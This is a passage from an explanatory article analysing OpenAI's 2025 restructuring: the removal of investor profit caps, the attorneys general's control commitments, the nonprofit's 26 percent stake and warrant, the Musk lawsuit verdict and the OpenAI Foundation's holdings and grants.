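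Hilton's objection is hard to answer because OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps for Microsoft and the first-round investors, who had accepted them when they invested. But Microsoft could block the restructuring, so OpenAI probably had to offer it something. That explains why Microsoft got a good deal, but it doesn't make the deal fair to the nonprofit.

### The May 2025 reversal

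OpenAI revised the plan on May 5, 2025. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC and become a large shareholder. The revised plan still removed the caps. Altman told employees that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

SoftBank didn't seem to mind, as its finance chief told an earnings call that "nothing has really changed", according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*. SoftBank's published condition concerned the waterfall (the order in which profits are paid out), which OpenAI still intended to replace. Other investors may have cared more about control. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of the company's unusual governance.

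### Altman's reason for removing the caps

Altman wrote that the capped structure made sense when it looked as if there "might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many great AGI companies. He didn't explain his reasoning further.

Altman may have meant that competition will hold down profits, so a limit on any one company's investors would matter less. Lovely replied that if OpenAI no longer expects enormous profits, the caps are irrelevant and investors have no reason to fight them. This slightly overstates the point, because some investors would reach their caps well before OpenAI made trillions. But Altman's argument still fails, because if investors could reach the caps, removing them cost the nonprofit money.

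Or he may have meant that OpenAI now had to compete for investors, who could buy uncapped shares elsewhere. This reading fits the rest of his letter better, since he wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions, and that PBCs had become standard for competitors such as Anthropic and xAI. Competition is a good reason to offer new investors uncapped shares, but it doesn't resolve Hilton's objection about the existing investors.

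The newest investors probably had, or would have had, the tightest caps, so investors' insistence on removing the caps doesn't show that they expected to make 100 times their money. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the newest investors' caps. If the 2024 investors had been limited to 6x, as Microsoft was in 2023, they would have reached their cap when OpenAI was worth about $942 billion, ignoring dilution. That is not far above its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

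The same point weakens an argument by Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago professor who opposed the restructuring. Obsolete quotes him as saying that a 100x cap "does not really constrain" OpenAI's ability to raise funds. He was probably right about 100x, but OpenAI had been offering single-digit caps since 2021.

### What the attorneys general required

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) names fair financial treatment of the nonprofit as one of her aims. On October 28, 2025, she announced that she would not object to the restructuring. Delaware and California had secured similar commitments from OpenAI:

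- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the PBC's board.

These commitments are about control. Neither Jennings's announcement nor the California Department of Justice's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI mentions the caps or gives a value for the residual. In agreeing not to object, California relied partly on OpenAI's own representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Delaware had Moelis to check the numbers, but its announcement did not include any.

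Former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and several legal advocates had campaigned against the restructuring. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), they called the result a substantial improvement on the December plan. They also pointed out two limits on the nonprofit's control. Shareholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves.

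### The exchange

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. Investors, employees and the nonprofit exchanged their old claims for interests in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up the residual and received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, while other investors and current and former employees held 47 percent. TechInformed's *SoftBank closes $41B OpenAI investment as Stargate buildout expands* reports that SoftBank invested the remaining $22.5 billion it had committed on December 26.

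Fortune put Microsoft's stake at around $135 billion. Under its caps, Microsoft could have received at most $92 billion, or about $110 billion after one annual increase, and only if OpenAI made enough profit to pay it. Its new shares were therefore worth more than that maximum on the first day.

Removing the caps was clearly worth a lot to Microsoft, although the comparison isn't perfect. Some of Microsoft's shares may reflect the money it invested in October 2024. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from it.

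Some critics thought 26 percent was too little for the nonprofit. Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026) argues that the low figure "requires an explanation", because nonprofits kept far more in some earlier conversions. According to Obsolete, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks control of the company should by itself have entitled the nonprofit to 20 to 40 percent. The nonprofit kept much of that control rather than selling it, which weakens his argument.

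### The warrant

The foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It pays only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the foundation gets. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that OpenAI hasn't said how many shares it could get.

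Suppose, for illustration, that the warrant covers a tenth of the company and OpenAI issues no other new shares. If OpenAI's value rose tenfold, from $500 billion to $5 trillion, the foundation would gain nothing by using the warrant, because it would be buying shares at their market price. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the foundation could buy $1 trillion of shares for $500 billion, a gain of $500 billion.

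The Information, as quoted by Obsolete, reported that the foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" at a $5 trillion valuation. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description, under which the warrant would only just be starting to pay out at that valuation.

Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would encourage the foundation to favor speed over caution. The terms, as OpenAI describes them, reduce this concern because the payment depends on the share price when the warrant expires in 2040, with no bonus for reaching a given price sooner. But the foundation now has a financial reason to want very fast growth.

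### When the old claim was worth more

Here is a simplified comparison of what the nonprofit gave up and what it received. Suppose OpenAI owed outside investors $261 billion, the total that Musk's lawyers gave for the 2023 terms, and the nonprofit received everything after that. If OpenAI pays out T billion dollars in total, the old claim is worth more than 26 percent of the shares when:

T − 261 > 0.26 × T

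This is true once payouts pass about $353 billion. If every cap had grown by 20 percent a year for five years, investors would be owed $649 billion, and the threshold would be about $878 billion.

| Total paid out | Old claim, original caps | Old claim, caps after five increases | 26 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 | $26 billion |
| $353 billion | $92 billion | $0 | $92 billion |
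| $500 billion | $239 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $739 billion | $351 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.74 trillion | $4.35 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The illustration leaves out the claims of people who invested after 2023, and the $261 billion may not include employees' claims. Adding either would raise the threshold. The illustration also omits the nonprofit's 2 percent share of earlier payouts, which would lower the threshold slightly. It doesn't account for the warrant, the long delay before any residual or the risk that there would never be one, all of which favor the new shares. But the 26 percent will shrink if OpenAI keeps issuing shares to others.

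The table also assumes that OpenAI pays out the same total with or without the caps. If the caps had stopped it from raising money, there might have been much less to share.

Even so, the choice depends heavily on the chance of enormous profits, the outcome for which OpenAI had designed the cap and in which the nonprofit gave up the most. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz argues that most of the money OpenAI makes across its possible futures is profit above $1 trillion. If the only possible outcomes are total payouts of $100 billion or $5 trillion, the old claim with the original caps is worth more on average when the chance of the $5 trillion outcome is above about 0.8 percent. If the better outcome is only $1 trillion, its chance has to be above 5 percent, or 22 percent if the caps have grown for five years.

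### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI replies that the foundation gets its money sooner. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to reducing the risks of AI.

This is a good argument, because the residual might not have arrived for many years, if ever. A charity that wants to protect people from AI needs to spend before the harm happens, so it could reasonably prefer a smaller sum now. But OpenAI could have provided money early without abolishing the residual, for instance by raising the nonprofit's 2 percent share of earlier payouts.

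OpenAI also points out that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Not For Private Gain answered that outsiders couldn't fully assess the terms because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the details of the caps or the warrant. Court documents have since revealed many of the caps, but not the number of shares under the warrant.

Harvard law professor John Coates testified for OpenAI at the Musk trial that the nonprofit had turned $60 million into $200 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That is an extraordinary return, but it doesn't help determine whether the nonprofit got a fair price for the residual.

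### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk asked the court to undo the recapitalization. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up gains that his expert put at $79 billion to $135 billion, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consulting firm that worked for OpenAI on the case. On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

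The verdict cut short the part of the trial about remedies, for which OpenAI's finance expert had already submitted written testimony. The court therefore never decided whether the exchange was fair to the nonprofit. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* calls a verdict on a time limit "a statement about timing, not purpose". Musk said he planned to appeal.

### The foundation's holdings and grants

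The foundation's stake has grown since the recapitalization. The New York Times obtained the foundation's tax filing for 2025, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. At the end of 2025 the foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The second figure is probably the value of the warrant, since IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) describes the holdings as equity and warrants. The $167 billion total made the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. It had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

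The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. It had owned the shares for only two months by then. IT之家 reported in December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, which limits how quickly the foundation can spend its wealth. That may change if OpenAI goes public. In June 2026 it filed confidentially to do so, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026), but it hasn't settled on a date.
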